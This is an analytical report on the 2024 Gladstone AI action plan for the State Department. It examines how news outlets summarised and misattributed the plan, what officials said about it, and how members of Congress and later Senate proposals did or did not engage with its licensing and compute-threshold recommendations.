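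### What each version told its readers

The executive summary is worded quite differently from TIME's headline. The phrases "extinction-level threat" and "quickly and decisively", which Perrigo quoted from the full text, do not appear in it. Harris and colleagues mention human extinction in a footnote, as the worst of the events they count as catastrophic. The word "extinction" appears elsewhere only in the bibliography, in the entry for an article on other people's warnings. Some of TIME's other strong lines, including the comparison with the introduction of nuclear weapons, do come from the summary.

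| Subject | Executive summary | TIME exclusive | CNN story by Egan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Footnote | Headline and first sentence | Headline and third paragraph |
| New federal agency | Yes, with licensing powers | Yes, with licensing powers | Yes, without details |
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | No | Yes, with a line just above GPT-4 as an example | "Limits" on computing power |
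| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | No | Yes, as something to consider urgently, possibly with jail terms | No |
| Emergency powers | Yes | No | "Emergency" safeguards |
| Lab experts' estimates of 4% to 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Statement that the views are not the government's | First page | Fifth paragraph | Fourth paragraph |

An insurance trade article gives a good idea of what people learned from the summary alone. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) covers stolen models, loss of control, export controls and a new regulator, but leaves out extinction, the training ban and open weights. Its headline was still alarming. Harris and colleagues had written of "weapons of mass destruction-like" risks, but Claims Journal dropped the "-like" and wrote that AI was creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction.

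GZERO read closely enough to find the extinction footnote, which it quoted in the introduction to its interview with Jeremie Harris and called "particularly worrying". VentureBeat had access to the full text, since it quoted passages that aren't in the summary, but its explainer presented the plan as a set of "practical measures" and never told readers that some training runs would become illegal.

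The Harris brothers' wording may have contributed to this. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the question wasn't how to stop AI development but how to introduce "common-sense safeguards", and Edouard Harris used a similar phrase with VentureBeat. That is mild language for a plan that asked Congress to outlaw training runs above a certain size. The brothers discussed the open-weights restriction with Perrigo on the record and supplied the full text on request, so they weren't hiding the harder proposals. But the thirteen-page version, which was the easiest to get, left out the training ban, their most drastic request to Congress, and a congressional aide could have read and agreed with all of it without learning that the ban was part of the plan.

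Harris and colleagues wrote in the summary that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that experts in the relevant subjects should vet them. Neither TIME nor CNN reported this caveat.

### How TIME presented the plan's chances

Perrigo called the recommendations "sweeping and unprecedented", described many of them as "previously unthinkable", and wrote that they would "radically disrupt the AI industry". Mowshowitz found "unthinkable" a strange word, because people who wanted to limit training compute had already settled on much the same design.

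Perrigo explained why such ideas were now under discussion by pointing to the pace of change since ChatGPT and to companies' plans to use 10 or 100 times more computing power. He also cited polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation. In these polls, more than 80% of Americans believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 77% of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI.

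TIME didn't describe the Institute's position or give the questions, dates or sample sizes. The figures are also weaker support for the plan than they look. Someone who says AI *could* cause a catastrophe may think the chance is tiny, and a voter who wants more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes. Neither figure measures how many people would accept a licensing agency, let alone a ban on training.

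The only outside expert in the story was Greg Allen of CSIS, who thought the government was very unlikely to adopt the ban. He was judging the ban's political prospects and practicality, and nobody in the article disputed the danger.

Egan's story had a similar gap. He quoted Jeremie Harris and government spokespeople, and noted that some people thought AGI was much further off, but he didn't name or quote any of them. He also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10%, and a survey at a Yale summit in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. These show that others shared Gladstone's concern, but they aren't evidence about the report itself. Readers of TIME and CNN could learn that the plan faced political obstacles, but neither outlet quoted anyone who thought Gladstone had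 misjudged the risk.

Perrigo, though, was careful to write that Gladstone had offered a compute threshold just above GPT-4 "as an example". Mowshowitz quoted that passage but still treated the numbers as proposals. According to Edouard Harris, Ben Brooks also treated them as proposals in most of his commentary, even though Mowshowitz had praised him for reading the document. If two people who had worked through the full text could miss the distinction, few readers of a news story would have remembered it.

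### Left, right and the trade press

Common Dreams (2024), a progressive news site, based its story largely on TIME's. It added that experts had warned that many AI companies were not acting responsibly, and cited a separate report on AI's resource use and its role in spreading climate disinformation. It welcomed an agreement among 18 countries to keep AI systems "secure by design", but said more action was needed.

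On the right, Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* was mostly straight news despite its headline. It combined quotations from the executive summary with TIME's account of the recommendations. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels*, a conservative commentary, drew on the Fox article but was much more hostile to the recommendations. The writer couldn't remember a new federal agency solving "much of anything" and wouldn't trust three-quarters of the people in Washington to manage a lemonade stand. The writer also argued that China and Russia would ignore international rules if they saw an advantage in AI, so the United States would only be limiting itself. The commentary mocked Vice President Kamala Harris, calling her the "Artificial Intelligence Czar" and saying she might or might not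 have known about the study.

The Hot Air writer still thought the report deserved attention, and admitted to going back and forth on whether AI would turn out like the Y2K bug, the computer date problem that was supposed to cause chaos in 2000 and mostly didn't. Both sites took the warning seriously, but Common Dreams distrusted the companies and Hot Air distrusted the government that would regulate them. These are only two articles, one from each side, but they fit both the bipartisan interest that licensing had already attracted in the Senate and the free-market objections to it.

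Outlets described the proposed training ban in weaker terms as the story spread. TIME reported the report's recommendation that Congress make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power. Fox Business described an agency "putting a leash on" the computing power of AI. Hot Air repeated the leash phrase and added that companies would need Washington's permission to exceed certain thresholds. A Hot Air reader would therefore have thought that a company could train a model of any size with a permit.

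Trade press coverage varied with readers' interests. Claims Journal wrote about catastrophic risk for insurers, and VentureBeat described the five lines of effort for its business and technology audience. TweakTown, a site for computer hardware enthusiasts, focused on limits to computing power and expressed surprise at the proposal on open models. It also overstated how strict the plan was, saying that companies would need permission to train *any* new model, although the licensing rule would apply only above a threshold.

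### Whose warning was it?

TIME, CNN and Claims Journal all used the word "commissioned" in their headlines, which at least suggests that someone outside the government did the work. Other outlets did not make that distinction. The Daily Mail's *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat* (2024) attributed the warning to a "State Department report". *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report* (2024), from the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, went further by implying that the government had verified the claim. WIOD's *State Dept* (2024), on a Miami radio station's website, left out the report and attributed the warning to the department itself.

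| Outlet | Attribution in the headline | Attribution in the story |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | "Government-Commissioned Report" | Gladstone wrote it, and the views are not the government's |
| CNN (Egan) | "State Dept.-commissioned report" | Gladstone released it, and the views are not the government's |
| Claims Journal | "Government Commissioned Report" | The State Department commissioned it, and it came from Gladstone |
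| Fox Business | "US-funded report" | The government commissioned it, and Gladstone issued it |
| Daily Mail | "State Department report" | Gladstone wrote it, and the views are not the government's |
| Hot Air | "Govt. Report" | The government commissioned it from Gladstone |
| Giant Freakin Robot | "Government Report" | The US government commissioned it |
| WIOD | "State Dept" | The State Department commissioned and "compiled" it |

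None of the eight headlines named the Biden administration or Gladstone. Most of the stories made the authorship clear further down, but people who saw only a headline in a search result or on social media could easily have believed that the State Department itself was predicting a threat to human survival.

WIOD quoted the report as advising that the "US government must be given new 'emergency powers'" over the technology, but those words match the Daily Mail's headline. The executive summary only mentions "defining emergency powers" as one part of a legal framework that Congress might create. WIOD very probably mistook the headline for the report's own text, then credited the State Department with compiling the report.

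Two outlets also took a quotation from Allen out of context. He had told TIME that "this recommendation" was extremely unlikely to be adopted, meaning the ban on training. Common Dreams put his remark after a sentence about creating a new agency and limiting AI's growth, and introduced it with "Experts say", although he was the only expert. TweakTown put it after the proposal on open models, which Allen also doubted but hadn't called extremely unlikely.

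Edouard Harris told TIME that restricting open weights was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make", but the Daily Mail presented the quotation as a comment on regulating chips. The Mail also inserted "[weaponized AI]" into a sentence about systems that their own developers can't control, which merged the report's two main dangers into one. Breaking News English's *AI an 'extinction-level threat' says study by experts*, a lesson for English learners, combined the summary's "clear and urgent need" with "quickly and decisively" from TIME's opening into a single statement.

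Each of these errors is small, and they are typical of reporters quickly rewriting each other's stories. The way the report was released made them more likely, because TIME had the full text before publication, while most other outlets had a summary without the details TIME was reporting. A writer on deadline who wanted to cover the training ban had to copy from Perrigo's story or wait for Gladstone's email.

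### Supporters, critics and reach

Advocacy groups spread the news on the first day. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized an open letter a year earlier calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, posted on X that a government-commissioned report had "identified" urgent national security risks. The three phrases quoted in the post all appear in the first two paragraphs of Perrigo's TIME article, and the word "identified" treats the report's warnings as established findings. Common Dreams embedded the post in its story. The Center for Genetics and Society, which works mainly on human biotechnology, reposted the opening of the TIME article on its site.

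Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, said it was heartening to see the issue "taken seriously at the highest levels", according to Krietzberg. That description was generous, since the $250,000 award came from a small office in one bureau. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the nonprofit Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important" because it urged the government to act fast.

The next day, VentureBeat, which called the report a "bombshell", collected several posts by critics. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, had found an old comment in which Edouard Harris called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. The comment shows that Harris took an unusual scenario seriously, but it isn't evidence about whether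 the labs' security was poor.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but endorsed another post, apparently one that called the survey of lab experts unscientific. This was a better objection, since so few people had answered the survey.

William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, which develops open-source tools, criticized the coverage itself. He wrote that "according to TIME" open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event, and called this a very silly claim. Perrigo had reported a worst case for advanced AI in general and, separately, a proposal to restrict open weights, but he hadn't written that open-source AI would cause extinction. Both points appeared in the same article under a headline about extinction, though, and Falcon probably wasn't the only reader to connect them.

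Krietzberg's article in TheStreet, about a week after the launch, supplied much of the skepticism that TIME and CNN had lacked. He had read the full report and thought its glaring hole was its reliance on AGI, which many experts thought might never exist. His two harshest quotations came from remarks that were not responses to the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said the year before that "There's no science in X risk" (the risk of human extinction), and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had told the New Yorker that the same people sold both "AGI utopia and doom". Krietzberg overstated his case when he wrote that the report ignored AI's current harms. It has a section answering the charge that catastrophic risks distract from those harms, though it offers no plan for dealing with them.

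Mowshowitz thought the report's official origin might be more persuasive than its arguments. He found little in it to move an informed skeptic, but suggested that government backing might give newcomers "social permission" to take the subject seriously. If he was right, the word "government" in headlines helped the report more than anything Gladstone had learned from its interviews, and the outlets that used the word most loosely helped it most.

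Egan's CNN wire story ran on the sites of local television stations including KRDO in Colorado, KTVZ in Oregon, ABC 17 News in Missouri and KION in California. These four stations are all owned by News-Press & Gazette and published the same text. In Bangladesh, The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans* retold the CNN story. The news clearly traveled far beyond people who follow AI policy, but the number of copies is a poor guide to how many people read it or how closely anyone had examined the report.

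## Did the report speak for the US government?

The report did not speak for the US government. Gladstone AI wrote it and the State Department paid for it, but neither the department nor the White House endorsed it when it came out. It is less clear how much the department's decision to pay should count in the report's favor.

### The disclaimer

On the first page of the action plan, Harris and colleagues write that they produced it "for review by the United States Department of State". They take responsibility for the contents and add that their views "do not reflect the views of" the department or the US government.

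"For review" means that the plan was written for the department to consider, and the department was free to reject every recommendation. The plan's statements, including any mistakes, are Gladstone's.

Taken literally, the disclaimer's statement about views is too broad. The plan calls for export controls on the advanced AI supply chain, and the US government had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the authors and the government clearly agreed on that point, at least in part. The disclaimer therefore can't mean that officials had read the plan and disagreed with all of it. The first page also carries the date of delivery, so the department had not yet reviewed the finished text, although it may have seen drafts.

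The wording is probably standard. Contractors for USAID, the US foreign aid agency, put nearly the same sentences on the front of many of their reports, though they usually use the milder wording that the views "do not necessarily reflect" the agency's. Think tanks use similar disclaimers. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023) carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the German Federal Foreign Office or the board of the association that published it.

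Sponsors have a practical reason to want such disclaimers. If the State Department had been required to endorse every sentence, each office with a stake in AI or trade would have wanted to approve the text, and a proposal to outlaw large training runs would almost certainly have been cut. The disclaimer let Gladstone write what it thought and left the department free to accept or reject the advice.

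### What officials said

TIME asked the State Department for comment several times before publishing its exclusive and got no reply. The department had received the 247-page report only two weeks earlier, and government press offices often don't answer questions, so the silence isn't good evidence of either embarrassment or approval.

An unnamed State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. The official said the department constantly assesses how AI fits with its goal of protecting US interests at home and abroad.

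That explanation makes the commission sound like routine monitoring, but the 2022 funding notice focused specifically on proliferation and security risks. The official's reminder about whose views these were is slightly more informative than the first-page disclaimer, because it came after the department had received the text and headlines about extinction had appeared. It suggests that the department did not want people to think it had adopted the plan. But the official would probably have said the same about any consultant's report, and Egan's story contains no official criticism of a particular finding or proposal.

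White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson also responded to CNN, calling Executive Order 14110 the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on AI's promise and risks. Patterson said the president and vice president would keep working with international partners and "urge Congress to pass bipartisan legislation" to manage the risks.

In the remarks that Egan quoted, Patterson did not mention Gladstone, a licensing agency or limits on training. The report recommended much stricter rules, and Patterson in effect replied that the administration already had a policy. The call for legislation overlaps with what Gladstone wanted, but it is so general that it could cover anything from labels on AI-generated images to a licensing regime, so a congressional aide could not have cited it as support for any particular part of the plan.

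Patterson was repeating a position the White House had taken months before Gladstone delivered its report. By the time Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, the White House was promising to pursue bipartisan legislation. That spring, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre would not say whether the administration would urge lawmakers to regulate AI when she was asked about an open letter on AI whose signatories included Elon Musk, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

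### The press briefings

Nobody asked about the report at the State Department's regular press briefings on 11, 12 or 14 March. The first took place a few hours after TIME published. It lasted more than an hour and began with a presentation of the department's budget, according to Rev's transcript, *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 3/11/24* (2024). AI came up when a USAID official listed AI specialists among the staff the agency hoped to hire. The State Department's transcript for 12 March, *U.S. Department Press Briefing* (2024), is mostly about Haiti, Ukraine and Gaza.

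The briefing on 14 March didn't mention Gladstone either, but it included the kind of explicit endorsement that Gladstone did not receive. A reporter asked whether the war in Gaza might turn a generation against Israel and the United States. In the State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2024), spokesman Matthew Miller referred the reporter to recent testimony by the Director of National Intelligence and said he would "on behalf of the State Department wholeheartedly endorse" it.

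At the same briefing, another reporter asked whether the department agreed with a published intelligence assessment that Israel would face armed resistance from Hamas for years. Miller deferred to the intelligence agencies and did not adopt their judgment as the department's, even though they are part of the US government. An official declining to adopt the views of a four-person consultancy is therefore very weak evidence that the department thought those views were wrong.

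### Another AI report, with more official standing

Four months before Gladstone's report launched, the State Department had published another report on AI and weapons. It came from the International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers on arms control, nonproliferation and related subjects, including the security aspects of new technologies. The Board advises the Secretary of State through the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, who also oversees it, according to a State Department notice (2024). The Bureau that paid for Gladstone's work answered to the same Under Secretary.

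The Board operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to give such committees a formal charter and a fair balance of viewpoints, and to open their meetings to the public unless an exemption applies. Unless another law or the president provides otherwise, these committees may only advise, and government officials make the decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Board meets at least quarterly, and some meetings are open to the public.

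Its AI report, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Verification*, is dated October 2023. Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins requested it, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. The findings cover subjects including nuclear proliferation, chemical and biological threats, autonomous weapons, supply chains and exports.

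Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) describes a 68-page document in which the Board said AI could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear weapons programs earlier, but was also "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". Nextgov's headline called the document a "State report", a shorthand that several outlets later used for Gladstone's report.

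The Board's AI report also carries a disclaimer that its views "do not represent official positions or policies" of the department or any other part of the government. The same disclaimer appears word for word in another study from that month, the International Security Advisory Board's *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023), so it can't be a comment on the contents of either.

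| | Gladstone's action plan | The Board's AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, through an open competition | Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins |
| Who wrote it | A private consultancy | A federal advisory committee |
| Who released it | Gladstone, with an exclusive in TIME | The State Department, on 16 November 2023 |
| Disclaimer | The views are not those of the department or the government | The views are not official positions or policies |
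| Official policy? | No | No |

Neither report was government policy, but the Board's had a better claim to official standing. A named senior official requested it, a permanent advisory body wrote it under public rules, and the department announced it. Gladstone published its own report, and the department confirmed its own role when CNN asked. The reports' disclaimers don't show these differences. Some senators later cited the Board.

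The Board's report also supports Gladstone on one part of weaponization risk. Both warned that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to build, so Gladstone's warning was close to what the department's established advisers were already telling it. That agreement does not extend to Gladstone's proposed ban on large training runs, which needs a separate argument.

### How much the commission should count for

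Critics could fairly say that the commission gave the report undeserved authority. The Bureau agreed to pay in 2022, before Gladstone had done the interviews or written the recommendations, so the payment isn't evidence that any of the recommendations are right. People still used it that way, as the Future of Life Institute did in its launch-day post. GZERO wrote that the government "turned to" Gladstone, which suggests that officials had sought out the best experts available, but Gladstone had brought the subject to the Bureau first.

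The Harris brothers had also tried other offices before they found an interested one, which creates a selection effect. If they had approached twenty offices, and each had a 10% chance of funding a study regardless of its merits, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. These numbers are invented, and the offices were not independent, but the calculation shows why one bureau's interest is weak evidence that the government as a whole was worried.

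However, the Bureau's staff had more experience than almost anyone in judging whether a technology might spread to people who would misuse it. They had plenty of established threats to spend money on, yet they opened the competition in October 2022, before ChatGPT, when officials got little public credit for showing an interest in AI. That is reasonable evidence that some specialists took the problem seriously on its merits, even if the authors' briefings helped to persuade them. The Board's report slightly strengthens the case, because it shows that interest in AI within the department reached at least as high as an Under Secretary.

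The commission may have improved the report's contents too. Jeremie Harris told CNN that the team had an "unprecedented level of access" to officials in the public and private sectors. He had an interest in saying so, and Egan's story doesn't show how much of the access came from the State Department's backing. But a small, little-known firm would probably have found it harder to meet government weapons specialists and lab executives without a federal sponsor. If so, better information justified some of the authority that the commission gave the report, although readers can't check most of that information.

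The department's decision to commission the report is therefore much better evidence that the question was serious than that Gladstone's answers were right. It gives some support to the idea that advanced AI belonged on a nonproliferation agenda in 2022, but almost none to the lab experts' 4% to 20% estimates or the proposed ban on training above a compute threshold. The department's spending on AI security after it received the report is a better guide to what it accepted.

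## What did members of Congress say in the first weeks?

Members of Congress said very little in public about the Gladstone report between its release on 11 March 2024 and the end of that month. The only reactions found are in a Straight Arrow News story, *Senate chairman says Congress ‘hardly up to the challenge’ of regulating AI*. The story is undated but calls the report "newly released".

### Three senators

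SAN reported that "multiple members of Congress" said three of the proposals sounded viable: a ban on training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a ban on releasing models under open-source licenses, and tighter controls on making and exporting AI chips.

SAN doesn't name these members, quote them or say how many there were. It is also unclear whether they were ready to outlaw large training runs, a step Greg Allen of CSIS had thought extremely unlikely. The three proposals differ a great deal, and the government already restricted chip exports to China, so a member could have liked that part and given a friendly answer about the whole list.

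The story quotes three senators by name, none of whom discusses the report's contents. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that he was no expert himself and that the committees responsible for AI were "hardly up to the challenge" in their own knowledge. He said Congress would need "a long lead in period".

SAN paired Durbin's remark with the report's warning that AI was advancing so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking. The remark supports that argument for interim rules, but it doesn't show that Durbin supported the rules themselves. If he thinks his colleagues don't understand AI, he may not want them to write criminal penalties for it.

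Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said no AI bill would reach the floor "in this Senate" because firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta didn't want one and had "bought and paid for" both parties. In April he was still criticizing Senate leaders for holding back AI bills (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections*, 2024). His prediction covered every AI bill, including mild ones, so it doesn't show how he rated Gladstone's ideas.

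Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the United States was "falling behind in AI technology, particularly in defense uses", and pointed to AI components that Ukrainians were finding in Russian weapons. Those components show that Russia uses AI in the war, but not that it is ahead. Gladstone worried instead that someone would steal the lead American labs already had. If the country were behind, a limit on American training runs would be harder to defend, though Blumenthal probably didn't mean his remark as an argument against one.

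No other comment on the report by a member of Congress or a congressional aide has turned up from those three weeks, not even an outright dismissal. Web searches covered senators' reactions, members' statements, the trade publication Inside AI Policy, a newsletter from the lobbying firm BGR, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the new House task force on AI. The searches did not cover the Congressional Record, members' press-release archives or other March hearings, so they could easily have missed a short floor speech or press release.

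### The licensing plan two of them already had

Hawley and Blumenthal were familiar with the idea of licensing AI before the Gladstone report. Hawley was the senior Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Blumenthal was its chair. They had announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

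The Office of Senator Blumenthal published the one-page framework. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop the industry from capturing its regulator.

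| | Hawley-Blumenthal framework | Gladstone's action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Developers of models like GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses | Developers of models above a compute threshold |
| Treatment of GPT-4 | Legal with a license | In the forbidden tier of the example thresholds |
| Ban on the largest training runs | No | Yes |
| Liability | Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits | Civil and criminal |
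| Emergency powers | No | Yes |
| Export controls | Yes, on models and hardware | Yes, on chips and the rest of the supply chain |
| Deepfakes, children's safety, election interference | Yes | No plan for them |

Both plans center on a licensing agency but would use it differently. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, Senator Blumenthal compared AI rules with those for cars and medical devices. Regulators in those fields expect to allow most products onto the market once the makers have met the standards, whereas Gladstone's ceiling on training runs would apply however careful a company was. Blumenthal also recalled telling Sam Altman that his own nightmare was mass unemployment, a very different fear from that of a model escaping its developers.

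So neither senator's support for licensing in March 2024 can be counted as a response to the Gladstone report. SAN had also questioned two of the senators most likely to be sympathetic. It didn't publish its questions, so the senators may not have been asked about the report's details.

Blumenthal had hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but SAN was still calling the plan a framework in March 2024. That delay makes Hawley's pessimism easier to understand.

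Advocates outside Congress had already drafted a bill. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated 11 March, is model legislation that provides for AI development permits, hardware monitoring, a dedicated government office, emergency powers and changes to liability law. The group wrote that the bill corresponded to the fourth line of effort in Gladstone's plan. The group had probably seen the plan before the public did, unless it added the comparison later. It said it was working with Congress, but the draft isn't evidence that any member wanted to introduce it.

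### The hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"

A House hearing on 21 March, ten days after the release, shows much more fully what some members thought about regulating AI. It was the second hearing on Executive Order 14110 held by the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it. Three of the four witnesses came from groups that favor light regulation: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The Democrats invited Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution.

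The main dispute was over the order's requirement to report large training runs. Mace argued that the Defense Production Act gives the president special powers in a war or national emergency, and that the country was not at war. She said that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. She called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal", according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Her prepared remarks, published in the committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), were more careful and attributed the legal objection to a letter from twenty state attorneys general.

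In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) set out the legal case in more detail. Presidents typically use the act to give government contracts priority, and sometimes to pay for more production capacity. Officials can also use it to collect information, but they mostly do so to find out where industry can't meet national defense needs. "There is no emergency here," Chilson wrote, arguing that the United States had no shortage of AI and that a reporting duty wouldn't produce more of it.

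This argument also mattered for Gladstone's interim safeguards, which might have relied on the same act, though nobody at the hearing made the connection. If the government couldn't use the act to require reports, it could hardly use it to halt training.

William Timmons, another South Carolina Republican, complained that unknown experts had written the order. He said of its threshold of 10^26 operations, "I do not think the American people have any idea what that means." He asked whether a chief executive or board members could go to jail for failing to comply, and Thierer replied that there were no answers yet. The Gladstone report gave even lower thresholds as examples and explicitly proposed criminal penalties.

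Chilson told Timmons that some companies might keep their models small to stay under the reporting threshold, which he saw as a loss for American leadership. Gladstone wanted a ceiling precisely to keep training runs smaller. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether to have a threshold even if they agreed on how companies would respond to it.

Huddleston said the order signaled to developers that they should "seek permission first", although it only required them to notify the government. The majority's witnesses would have found an actual permission requirement even less acceptable. In a footnote to his written testimony, Thierer (2024) asked Congress to give existing agencies a chance before adding "another federal bureaucracy or burdensome licensing regime". Chilson observed that America had no "Federal Computer Agency" to regulate software, and argued that no single agency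 could know enough to oversee all its uses. That objection is weaker against the agency Gladstone proposed than against a regulator for all software, because Gladstone's agency would have dealt with a narrow class of very large models.

Eric Burlison of Missouri called the order "an authoritarian move" because people who had never run for office wrote it. Tim Burchett of Tennessee said he didn't understand AI and feared that the government would regulate it anyway and hurt it. Durbin had admitted a similar lack of understanding to SAN, but he talked about the time Congress would need to prepare, while Burchett treated his own as a reason to hold back on regulation.

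Mace also objected on security grounds. Hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before, and she asked whether the Commerce Department could protect the "crown jewel secrets" of AI companies. Gladstone shared her fear of theft but saw the labs as the weak point. Her objection would also apply to a licensing agency, which would need at least as much sensitive information as the department was collecting.

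Some of the Republican criticism would not have applied to Gladstone's licensing agency, because Congress would have created it by law. Timmons said that Congress "does need to act", and Burchett asked whether Congress would be better suited than the president to regulate AI. But Mace said that a "plethora" of existing laws already covered AI, that Congress should "first do no harm", and that unnecessary new laws could delay lifesaving discoveries. The House Oversight Committee majority's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024) says in its headline that the reporting requirements "will stifle U.S. innovation". Members who thought so were very unlikely to vote for licenses, let alone a ban. Only four Republicans attended the hearing, though, and Hawley's framework shows that the party was not united against licensing.

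### How the Democrats defended the order

Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, defended the order mainly by attacking Congress. "This is not a serious Congress," he said, as quoted in The Washington Times (2024). By his count, it had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. He argued that because Congress wasn't doing its job, the president had an obligation to deal with something as urgent as AI. He also quoted witnesses the Republicans had invited to the previous hearing who had praised the order as an important step.

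Connolly said none of the 28 AI bills before Congress had become law. He took the number from Chilson's spoken testimony, but Chilson had written 78, which fits the "more than 75" SAN reported.

Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts called the charge of overreach "absurd" and talked about biased algorithms, facial recognition and deepfake pornography. Stephen Lynch, also of Massachusetts, warned that almost anyone could now "weaponize AI", by which he meant fake photos, videos and audio clips in elections. He cited a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the primary. Turner Lee called the order "preparation" and urged Congress to pass its own laws.

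Burchett asked what national security concerns justified using the Defense Production Act. Chilson mentioned the rivalry with China. Turner Lee, who disagreed with Chilson about nearly everything else, said soon afterwards that the act had been a push to keep the country from falling behind, particularly behind China. Nobody defended the order by arguing that AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or that it could escape its developers' control.

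The House Oversight Committee transcript doesn't mention Gladstone or its report from Mace's opening to the adjournment, and the transcript's index lists no additional documents. The written testimony of Chilson, Thierer and Huddleston doesn't mention them either. The report was an obvious one to cite at that point, since it argued at length that AI was a national security emergency.

Huddleston (2024) warned in that testimony against "a rush to respond to worst-case scenarios", but this is very weak evidence that she had the report in mind, because critics of AI regulation were already using such language. Thierer's testimony included a similar complaint about "hypothetical, worst-case scenarios" out of science fiction, which he took from an article he had published on 21 February, before Gladstone delivered the report.

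Members did not mention the Gladstone report partly because the hearing was about presidential power. Republicans had little reason to bring up a report that called for much stricter rules. The Democrats' silence is more informative, because they were trying to show that AI was urgent enough for the president to act alone. They may not have known about the report, or they may have thought that deepfakes and a fake Biden robocall would persuade more people than a warning about extinction.

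## Did the report reach the letters, reports and bills that Congress produced?

Apart from Mark Beall's own testimony, searches found no citation of the Gladstone report in any letter, report, bill or hearing that Congress produced between April 2024 and December 2026. They did not cover every page of the Congressional Record or of the longest committee documents, so they may have missed a passing mention.

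Several documents resemble parts of the action plan, but this is weak evidence of influence because licensing, compute thresholds and fears about AI-assisted weapons were familiar in the Senate before Gladstone published anything. A note, a credit in a press release or a named adviser would be much better evidence. One later bill has a named adviser, but he wasn't from Gladstone.

### The four senators' letter

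On 16 April 2024, five weeks after the Gladstone report came out, four senators proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They set out the plan in a letter to Schumer and the three colleagues preparing the Senate's AI roadmap. A press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first framework in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from future AI models.

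None of the letter's 28 notes cites Gladstone. The senators could have cited its report where they listed the State Department among the bodies that had warned about AI and weapons, since the department had paid for the 247-page report on that subject. The note there cites the International Security Advisory Board's AI report instead.

Gladstone's disclaimer can't fully explain this, because the Board's report carried a similar one. The senators ignored the Board's disclaimer and attributed the outside advisers' warning to the department itself. They may still have preferred the Board's report because it had more official standing.

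The dates in the notes suggest a simpler explanation, that whoever compiled them had probably finished before Gladstone released its report on 11 March. Fourteen notes give February 2024 as the date a web link was last checked, one gives 18 December 2023, and none gives March or April. The only source with a 2024 publication date is a web article about a criminal chatbot, and that link was also checked in February. The senators cited the 2023 edition of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, and the new edition came out on the same day as Gladstone's report. Romney's remark that the group had spent "the last several months" on the framework fits this timing.

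The senators' staff still had five weeks to add a note on the Gladstone report. The omission suggests that nobody thought the report justified reopening a nearly finished draft. It doesn't show whether they had read the report or what they thought of it.

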